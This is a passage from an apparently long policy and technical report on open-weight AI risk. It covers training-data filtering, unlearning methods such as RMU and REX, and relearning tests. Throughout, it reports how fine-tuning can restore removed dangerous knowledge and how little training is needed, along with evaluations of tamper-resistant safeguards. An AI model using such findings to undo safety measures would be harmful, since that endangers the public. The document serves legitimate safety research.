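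That history is less reassuring for models that can also turn the flaws into working attacks, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. For hacking, the first premise looks sound if it is limited to serious harm, but nobody has yet shown that a small group could cause a catastrophe this way. The evidence is weaker for biology. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), say it is uncertain whether the danger that AI will help unskilled people build biological weapons is real or hypothetical.

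A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can control because they are scarce and hard to make. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no equivalent input. Chips come closest, since one company in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced ones and depends on machines from one Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may eventually make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the core techniques for building AI systems are well known.

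Chip controls seem to have some effect. ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as short of computing power, and their largest training runs remain well below 10^26 operations. But those runs were large enough to produce GLM-5.3, and the cost of reaching the same level keeps falling.

A terrorist group doesn't need to train a model if it can download one. For the people Hendrycks and colleagues worry about most, access therefore depends on a developer's decision to publish, and only the government of the country where the developer works can readily forbid publication. This means the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

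**States share an interest.** China's commerce ministry came close to endorsing this premise when it said, according to Global Times, that AI attack tools could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them. But a government can want to keep such tools from terrorists and still benefit from spreading capable models. Webster writes that open weights bring China benefits including goodwill abroad, customers for its cloud companies and pressure on the prices of American rivals. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, though he thinks cyber threats to China itself could change their minds.

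Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. They add that the system grew out of a global consensus formed after people had seen the bomb used. American and Chinese AI rules fall well short of a cartel. Both governments exempted published weights, and the newest American rule treats China as the main target rather than as a partner. A single country that stays out can also do more damage than in the nuclear case, because one published copy of a model can supply everyone, while a rogue uranium supplier eventually runs out.

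Their last objection is that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while an older AI model is just less useful than a newer one. This is a good argument against treating AI like a nuclear weapon in contests between states. It matters less for misuse, because a criminal needs only a model good enough to break into the target. It also makes the line harder to draw, since AI has no equivalent of a country's first nuclear test.

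### Enforcement and time

The burdens of even a workable system could outweigh its benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear nonproliferation, even with a physical bottleneck to rely on, has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. They expect that without such a bottleneck, governments will keep tightening the rules as each control fails. Limits on chips could lead to licences for open weights, then to limits on hosted access and even on where AI researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of controls to say in advance where they would stop.

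Opponents of controls on models cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code for one encryption method on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations eventually relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects its users, whereas a model that writes exploits can directly harm others. But it does show how hard it is to stop people from copying information that many of them have good reasons to want.

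Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary when it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June letter to Anthropic did all three. A published rule with a clear threshold and a comment period would not bypass normal lawmaking, but it would be slower. Tech Policy Press rejects a ban on open weights but proposes requiring developers to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels.

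Supporters of controls can reply that even a barrier that eventually fails is useful, because it gives defenders time to prepare. The critics largely accept this. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls give a country "a window of time" before competitors catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models with the government before release, if done well, could help defenders get ready. But they estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, and conclude that governments should focus on adaptation, which they call resilience. This includes AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of DNA orders. They concede that the US government has been slow to fund these measures.

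A few months would be worth having if defenders used them better than they did under Project Glasswing. Announcing a control in advance can also undermine it. ChinaTalk points out that China's draft rule exempts models that are already public, which gives developers a reason to rush to release their largest models before the rule becomes final.

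## Keeping a capability out of a new model during training

If a developer never teaches its model a dangerous skill, every copy of the weights will lack the skill too. The main method is training-data filtering, which means leaving material on a dangerous subject out of the data the model learns from. Filtering happens before or during training, so the developer must decide early which subjects are dangerous.

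### From a subject to a filtered model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how to filter a subject out of training data. The team, which included researchers from AISI, wanted to train language models that knew little about biological threats but were otherwise normal.

They first defined the subject, using 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats as examples of what to remove and 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. Other researchers had collected these papers for WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

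The team next had to score the roughly 410 million documents in the main training data, so they began with a check that took little compute. They used a language model to extract technical terms from the threat papers and made a list of 6,178. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then gave each remaining document a score between 0 and 1. The same facts can appear in lectures, news articles and exam questions, so the team also trained the classifier on versions of the papers in those forms.

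The developer then chooses a cut-off, removes every document that scores above it, and trains the model on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They repeated some documents when training the filtered models, so that these got as much training as an unfiltered one. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power training required. The team then tested what each model knew about the filtered subject and about other subjects.

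### Choosing the cut-off

A lower cut-off removes more dangerous documents but also more harmless ones. Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and tries three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,800 | 200 | 40,000 |

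Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 removes another 2,000 dangerous documents and another 5,000 harmless ones, or 2.5 harmless documents for each dangerous one. Lowering it again to 0.01 removes only 800 more dangerous documents but 34,000 more harmless ones, a ratio of more than 42 to 1.

Whether to go that far depends on what a model could learn from the documents that remain. If the 1,000 documents missed at 0.1 cover the same facts as the 9,000 removed, the model may still learn much of the subject. Losing 40,000 of the 990,000 harmless documents could also make the model noticeably worse at subjects like vaccines and infectious disease, because most of the lost documents would probably be about those subjects.

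O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much data rather than too little. They set the classifier's cut-off at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, when developers use a smaller amount of higher-quality data. A cut-off of 0.5 removed about 2%. They also trained models on data filtered with the keyword list alone, which removed more than 8% of the main training data.

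In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. That share was probably much lower on ordinary web pages, because more than a third of the test documents were dangerous. When the team added the classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, they removed less than 1% of the main data, which suggests that most of what the list removed was harmless.

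### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version of the test without answer choices.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers not listed | General knowledge |
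|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answers were not listed, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored roughly 10 points above chance, perhaps because they could still rule out unlikely answers. Their average score on four general-knowledge tests hardly changed. The unfiltered model had also learned little about the subject, so the experiment cannot show how well filtering would work on a large model that learns more from each document.

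To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the team fine-tuned the models on the threat papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing methods that suppress knowledge after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression methods the team tested, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

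Each attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a real attacker could train for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good training material may be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its data and tests, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how good the material would have to be.

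The team also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, using a language model to write incorrect versions of the papers. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping out knowledge than for preventing behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be abusive without knowing rare facts, whereas detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, likewise think filtering may work better against help with weapons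 than against offensive text. They add that developers can hardly be sure of removing every harmful document from datasets this large.

### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to reduce the harm from dangerous documents that filters miss. The method, selective gradient masking, keeps dangerous documents in the training data but confines most of what the model learns from them to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

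In ordinary training, each document can change weights throughout the model. With selective gradient masking, the effect depends on the document's label:

- A document labelled dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
- The model processes a document labelled harmless with the reserved weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- A document with no clear label can change any of the weights.

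After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method works despite labelling errors because training on the labelled documents directs knowledge of the subject into the reserved weights. When the model is then trained on a dangerous document that has no label, most of the change still occurs in those weights.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on short stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million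 parameters, but all of these models are tiny.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Training with their method took about 5% to 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

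Selective gradient masking slows retraining no more than strict filtering does. With either method, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, compared with 85 million after weak filtering and only 13 million after RMU, a method for unlearning a subject after training. The advantage of selective gradient masking over filtering is therefore that it copes with labelling errors and preserves nearby subjects.

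The method could also produce two models from one training run. The developer could, for example, give vetted biologists the complete model and everyone else the version without the reserved weights. But the developer would then have to protect the complete weights from theft.

Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text about biology, because models this small score too poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge for the results to be informative. Their experiments show that the method can work, but not that it would stop a large model from helping with a weapon.

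### Training against a subject

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains the model on filtered data but, after every 50 ordinary steps, takes one step in the opposite direction on the documents that were filtered out, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The aim is to make the subject harder to learn later.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the 20% of text with the most medical content from a collection of educational web pages, and used the most medical quarter of the removed documents for the negative steps. They trained models of four sizes and counted how many tokens of medical papers each one needed before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

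| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage over filtering grew quickly with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used weaker negative steps for the largest model. General performance barely fell. Performance on biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell somewhat more than it did after filtering alone.

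However, every model regained the capability, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's original training text. DETER increases the amount of training an attack needs, but at these model sizes that amount is still small.

The advantage was also smaller on medical exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning the two largest models well past the point of recovery. The DETER models stayed worse at the questions than the filtered ones, but by the end they were no worse than models trained without individual medical words instead of whole documents. Glarou and Jaggi suggest combining the two methods, which they have not yet tried.

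### Comparing the three experiments

The three experiments give very different impressions of how long filtering lasts.

| Experiment | Parameters | Filtered subject | Fine-tuning needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Filtering still effective after about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
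| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 100,000 tokens |

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. O'Brien and colleagues asked the models questions about particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the text of medical papers, which could improve if the model picked up the papers' style and vocabulary without learning much medicine. The models, training data and attack methods also differed.

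Comparisons within each experiment are therefore more useful than the token counts. They show that filtering lasts longer than training a model on everything and then suppressing a subject, and that negative steps during training can add to the effect of filtering. They do not show that DETER would protect a model like O'Brien's for 20 times 300 million tokens.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Moonshot gave a little more detail when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026.

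The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found hacking material in the model's mid-training data and reinforcement-learning environments. Mid-training is a later stage in which a model learns from more carefully chosen text, and the environments are practice tasks that reward the model for succeeding. Moonshot says it removed the material from both and kept general coding. If it did not also filter the larger body of data from the earliest stage of training, the model will still have learned about hacking from ordinary web pages.

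Moonshot tested how well K3.1 Pro could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. It scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%. The measures therefore doubled the model's shortfall from a perfect score, from 9.5 to 19 points. That could matter to an attacker who gets only one chance at a target, but it might make very little difference to one who can keep trying.

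These are Moonshot's own figures, and nobody outside the company had verified them when The Indian Express reported the launch. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by November 4. Anyone who has the weights can test the model independently and also try to restore what the filtering held back. The two scores are for the model as it left training, so they don't show how much fine-tuning would be needed to restore it.

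Outsiders could start by testing K3.1 Pro on The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI. K3.1 Pro's result would show how much of that gap it has closed despite the filtering.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This allows it to publish a model that is better at hacking than any other open-weight model, as long as some closed model is at least as good. DeepSeek's release tiers are stricter on this point because they set extra conditions for any model that matches the strongest open-weight one.

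Tencent followed in November with Hy4, which The Straits Times described as trained with limited cybersecurity data. Limiting data on a subject may achieve much less than removing it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment with Spanish, filtering quickly became less effective once even a small share of the text got through. To show how much the limit affected Hy4, Tencent would need to compare it with a version trained without the limit, as Moonshot did, and outsiders would need to check the result.

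### Material supplied after training

A model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of the threat papers and gave their models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well. They had trouble using the summaries when the team also applied circuit breaking, which disrupts the way a trained model processes a subject. But no combination of defences worked once the team both fine-tuned a model and gave it the summaries.

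Search tools can automatically supply a model with material that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document doesn't need the model to find it, so the model may add little. It may add more for a beginner who can find a difficult paper but needs help understanding it. Filtering gives the most protection when the missing knowledge is hard to find or scattered over many sources.

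This weakness can be useful in a hosted model. A provider could train one filtered model for everyone and give only vetted scientists access to a library of sensitive papers. But anyone who has the papers can supply them to an open-weight model.

### Hacking and ordinary programming

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A model has to understand what a program does to find a flaw in it, and has to write and debug code to exploit that flaw. Bengio and colleagues note that the coding skills customers value most could also help with cyberattacks. A developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining the product.

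This overlap probably explains why K3.1 Pro still scored 81% and beat its predecessor. As OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested, a developer that makes its model better at using tools and finishing tasks will probably make it better at hacking too, even after removing every document about attacks from the training data.

Retraining a model on software flaws is also likely to be easier than retraining it on dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good material will hold back people who want to restore dangerous biological knowledge. But descriptions of software flaws are much easier to find, because defenders publish them so that others can protect themselves.

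### Older models

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 remain free to download, so people who already use them for hacking can continue to do so even if K3.1 Pro is filtered. If K3.1 Pro is better than both even after filtering, its release still gives attackers something new.

Filtering K3.1 Pro can therefore deny attackers, at most, the difference in capability between its filtered and unfiltered versions, and only until somebody publishes a model as capable as the unfiltered one. Filtering would achieve more with a model that would otherwise be the first open-weight model with a particular skill. That may still be possible for some biological skills, if no open-weight model has them yet. The developer has to decide what to filter before training, because removing an overlooked subject afterward means retraining the model or trying to make it unlearn the subject.

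## Removing a capability from a trained model and testing whether it is gone

In unlearning, the developer adjusts a finished model's weights to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject and keep everything else. For a large model, this is cheaper than retraining on filtered data.

Current methods can make a model fail a written test on a dangerous subject while keeping it nearly as good at most other things. They are much worse at preventing the knowledge from returning when somebody trains the model further, which anyone can do if its weights are open.

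### Two aims in one loss

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Most unlearning methods use a loss with two parts, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, write in roughly this form:

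total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss rises when the model gets worse at the retain set or behaves differently on it than before. λ weights the retain loss. If λ is too low, unlearning damages the whole model, and if it is too high, the dangerous knowledge stays.

Gradient ascent, an early method, trains the model to predict the forget set badly and has no retain loss. Because a prediction can always get worse, the training has no natural stopping point. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried it on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. The model's score on questions about dangerous biology fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, no better than guessing, but its score on school mathematics also fell, from 85.8% to zero. When they added a retain loss, the model kept most of its mathematical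 ability but still scored 81.0% on the biology questions.

### How RMU works

Those biology questions are WMDP-Bio, the test that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models. It is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both WMDP and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that researchers still compare new methods with.

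RMU changes the model's internal activity instead of training it on different answers. A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use to work out what comes next. RMU picks one layer and trains the model with this loss:

loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

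- h(t) is the hidden state of token t in the model that is learning to forget.
- u is a direction that the developer chooses at random and then keeps fixed.
- c sets how far along that direction the hidden states should move.
- h₀(t) is the hidden state of the same token in the original model.
- α is the weight on the retain part, like λ in the general formula.
- The double bars with a square stand for the squared distance between two hidden states.

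The first part pulls the hidden states of dangerous text towards one arbitrary point, so the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal regardless of the text's content. The second part keeps the hidden states of harmless text where they were.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and the target c·u were (3, 4). If a token of dangerous text has the hidden state (1, 0), its squared distance from the target is 20, which is the first part of the loss. If a harmless token's hidden state has drifted from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), the squared distance is 0.25, and multiplying it by an α of 10 makes the second part 2.5. An adjustment that moves the dangerous token to (2, 2) cuts the first part from 20 to 5, so it lowers the total loss as long as the second part grows by less than 15.

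*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its WMDP score fell from 64.3% to 30.4% in biology and from 44.7% to 27.1% in cybersecurity. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4% to 57.5%. The model also produced gibberish in response to some texts that mentioned viruses or hacking, so a user with a harmless question about either might get a useless answer.

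### Refused, hidden or gone

A low score on WMDP can mean three things. The model may have the knowledge but refuse to use it, as gpt-oss did on OpenAI's written biology questions. The knowledge may be hidden, so that the weights still contain it but the model no longer uses it when answering. Or the knowledge may be gone, so that the model would have to learn the subject like a model never trained on it.

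RMU's loss is equally low whether the facts are removed from the weights or all remain there but the model can no longer access them.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) help explain why hidden knowledge returns so easily in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B as it read a forget set, and ranked the directions along which that activity varied. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the model along these dominant directions, and further training often reversed more than 90% of the change. Changes along the minor directions lasted longer.

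Their simplified theory gives the share of a change that further training reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−k·σ²·T)

σ² is how much the activity varies along the direction, T is the number of training steps and k is a constant. If k·σ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 30 steps reverse about 95% of the change. If σ² is a hundredth as large for another direction, 30 steps reverse about 3%. Most unlearning methods therefore seem to concentrate their changes in the directions that an attacker can reverse fastest.

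### How to test for removal

A tester can separate the three outcomes in stages. The tester first asks ordinary questions, and a model that still answers them correctly still has the capability. The tester then asks the same questions in other forms, such as without multiple-choice options, in another language, or as part of a longer task. This catches many refusals and the shallowest forms of hiding.

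In the third stage, the tester gives the model a limited amount of further training and measures its score at intervals to draw a recovery curve. The return of removed knowledge through such training is called relearning. Any model can learn a subject from suitable material, so the curve means little until the tester compares it with that of a similar model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, its weights still held something that helped it relearn.

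Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test whose training material doesn't supply the answers. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the tester splits the facts into two groups that reveal as little as possible about each other, and the developer tries to remove both from the model. The tester then trains the model on the first group, about 80% of the facts, and asks questions only about the second. If the model can answer them correctly again, the second group must have still been in the weights.

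Suppose a developer has tried to remove 1,000 facts about a dangerous subject from a model. The tester trains the model on 800 of them and then asks it four-choice questions about the other 200. The tester does the same with the original model and with a model that never learned the subject.

| Stage | Original model | Unlearned model | Model never taught the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 80% | 28% | 27% |
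| Rephrased questions | 79% | 33% | 27% |
| After 50 training steps | 80% | 62% | 28% |
| After 200 training steps | 80% | 74% | 31% |
| After 1,000 training steps | 81% | 78% | 40% |

On ordinary questions, the unlearned model scores as low as the one that never learned the subject. On the rephrased questions the two differ by 6 points, but with only 200 questions that could be chance. The further training shows that the knowledge was hidden, not removed. After 200 steps, the unlearned model has regained 46 of the 52 points it lost (88%), while the other model has gained only 4.

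If the unlearned model had stayed near 31%, the developer would have had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. If both models had reached 74%, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the models could apparently have inferred the other 200 facts from the 800.

This test is expensive mainly because its control, a model that never learned the subject, needs its own training run. Researchers often avoid that cost by using invented facts. With TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, they teach a model about some of the authors, make it forget them, and compare it with a copy that never learned about them. Such tests are cheap, but forgetting a few invented biographies is probably easier than forgetting a science that appears in many forms in the model's training data.

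### What relearning tests have found

Xiao and colleagues, who report that Deeb and Roger found recovery rates above 88%, used the same design in 2026 and got similar results for RMU. In their cybersecurity experiment, RMU also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 52.8%, a much larger loss in general performance than McKinney and colleagues reported.

O'Brien and colleagues had already seen ordinary text undo suppression, and two studies from 2026 confirm that knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to restore it. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life sciences removed, and most of the biology that RMU had suppressed came back. McKinney and colleagues trained the RMU version of Zephyr on Wikipedia articles, and within 200 steps it regained the biology score it had before RMU.

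| Who tested RMU | Model and subject | Further training | Original score | After RMU | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | Other facts about the subject | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, biology | Other facts about the subject | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, biology | General instructions | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
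| McKinney and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, biology | Wikipedia articles | 64.3% | 30.4% | About the original score |

A company that downloads an unlearned model and adapts it for customer service could therefore restore dangerous knowledge without knowing it.

One recent test seems to point the other way. Li and colleagues also applied RMU to Zephyr-7B and then trained it on separate documents about dangerous biology. After 125 steps it scored 34.8%, compared with 65.4% for a version without unlearning. But their training changed the weights much less at each step than McKinney's did. Together, the two results show that saying a model "survived fine-tuning" means little without specifying how much fine-tuning and what kind.

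*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, an August 2026 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On this view, a developer can at best make the work too burdensome for most attackers. A useful test of tamper resistance therefore measures how much training, material and skill it takes to bring the capability back.

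### Earlier attempts to make removal last

Two older ideas try to make a removed capability harder to restore. The first is tamper-resistant training, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced as TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model, measures how well they restore the dangerous knowledge, and adjusts the weights so that such attacks work less well.

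Every simulated attack takes computing power, and the developer can simulate only attacks it has thought of. McKinney and colleagues say that defences against fine-tuning typically damage the model's other abilities more than ordinary unlearning does. The knowledge also stays in the weights, as Jin and colleagues point out, so an attack the developer did not foresee may still recover it.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used published defences of this kind as case studies and attacked them again under somewhat different conditions. A defence that had passed its original test could fail after small changes to the set-up. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is durable. A developer that tests its own defence also has little reason to look for the attack that breaks it.

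The second idea is to distil the unlearned model into a fresh one, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The fresh model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it has little chance to pick up knowledge that doesn't appear in them.

Distillation deals directly with the problem of hidden knowledge, but it needs much of the computing power of a new training run. For the largest models, that removes most of unlearning's advantage over filtering the data and retraining. Distillation makes more sense for a developer that already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one, because it would do most of that training anyway.

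### Sealing the paths that training uses

The methods researchers proposed in 2026 are meant to make removal more durable for less money. Li and colleagues base theirs on how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the signal that reaches it, and in many models that signal passes through gates, small switches inside each layer. When a gate's input is far below zero, the gate barely responds to small changes in that input, so almost no signal gets through and the weights behind it hardly change.

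In the type of gate used in Llama and Qwen models, a small change in the input changes the output by 0.5 times as much when the input is 0, but by only about 0.0004 times as much when the input is −10. All else equal, training would change the weights of a gate with an input of −10 about 1,200 times more slowly than those of a gate with an input of 0.

Li and colleagues first fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden material and note which gates become more active. They then throw the copy away, return to the original weights and train with a loss of three parts:

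total loss = forget loss + λₛ × seal loss + λᵣ × retain loss

The seal loss pushes the inputs of the chosen gates below a set threshold. In practice, it closed the gates only partly. On Qwen3.5-2B, their average response fell by about 24%, far less than the 1,200-fold reduction that is mathematically possible.

After 125 steps of further training, the sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on WMDP's biology questions, and the version with RMU alone scored 34.8%. On the cybersecurity questions, they scored 30.2% and 32.5%. The test was too weak to show whether sealing adds much.

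A second test asked whether sealing could stop a model from learning about TOFU authors it had not been trained on. The result depended heavily on whether the defender and the attacker used the same facts about those authors. On Qwen3.5-9B, sealing held a measure of how much text the model could reproduce to 45.1% after the attacker's training when the facts were the same. When they differed, the figure reached 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without it. The
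 second case matters more because a developer will rarely know exactly what material an attacker has. Sealing did help somewhat in that case with most of the smaller models.

### Experts that the developer can remove

Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory move dangerous knowledge into parts of the model that they can cut out. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time.

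REX adds eight new experts to every layer. They begin as copies of the existing experts that are used more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. Further training uses selective gradient masking, the method of Shilov and colleagues, to confine dangerous material to the new experts, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the appropriate experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

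Shilov and colleagues had to apply the masking while the model first learned the subject, whereas REX works on a finished model. REX also yields a complete version for authorised users. With the experts restored, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on WMDP biology, close to its original 83.2%.

The next table shows what happened to the biology scores after the 250 million tokens of general fine-tuning. In the fourth column, the developer fine-tuned the complete model and then removed the experts. In the fifth, the developer removed the experts before fine-tuning.

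| Model | Original | After REX | Fine-tuned first, experts removed afterwards | Fine-tuned after the experts had gone | RMU alone, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the fourth column, which is the right one for a developer that wants to finish training its own model before release. Someone who downloads the model cannot reattach experts that the developer has withheld, so the fifth column is the better guide to what happens after release. In that column, REX still beats RMU, but by 5 points on Gemma 4 and 15 to 17 points on the other two models.

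In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning seems to have reversed the effect of RMU but not the effect of deleting the experts. Deleting the experts alone left Qwen3.5 at 62.9% and Intern-S2 at 64.3%. RMU then brought both down to around 30%, and fine-tuning returned them almost exactly to their scores before RMU. Gemma 4 did not follow this pattern.

REX's deletion was harder to reverse in cybersecurity. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5 afterward raised its score only from 28.2% to 35.9%, compared with 57.6% before the deletion.

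The method also lowers performance in nearby subjects. After the biology removal, Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten subjects in biology and health made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss. The fine-tuning material contained no life sciences, so the experiment shows how well REX withstands ordinary customisation but not how well it would withstand an attacker who trains the model on biology.

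### Updates that a provider can apply again

The method that McKinney and colleagues propose, K-FADE, builds the second aim of unlearning into each step it takes:

new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹ × g

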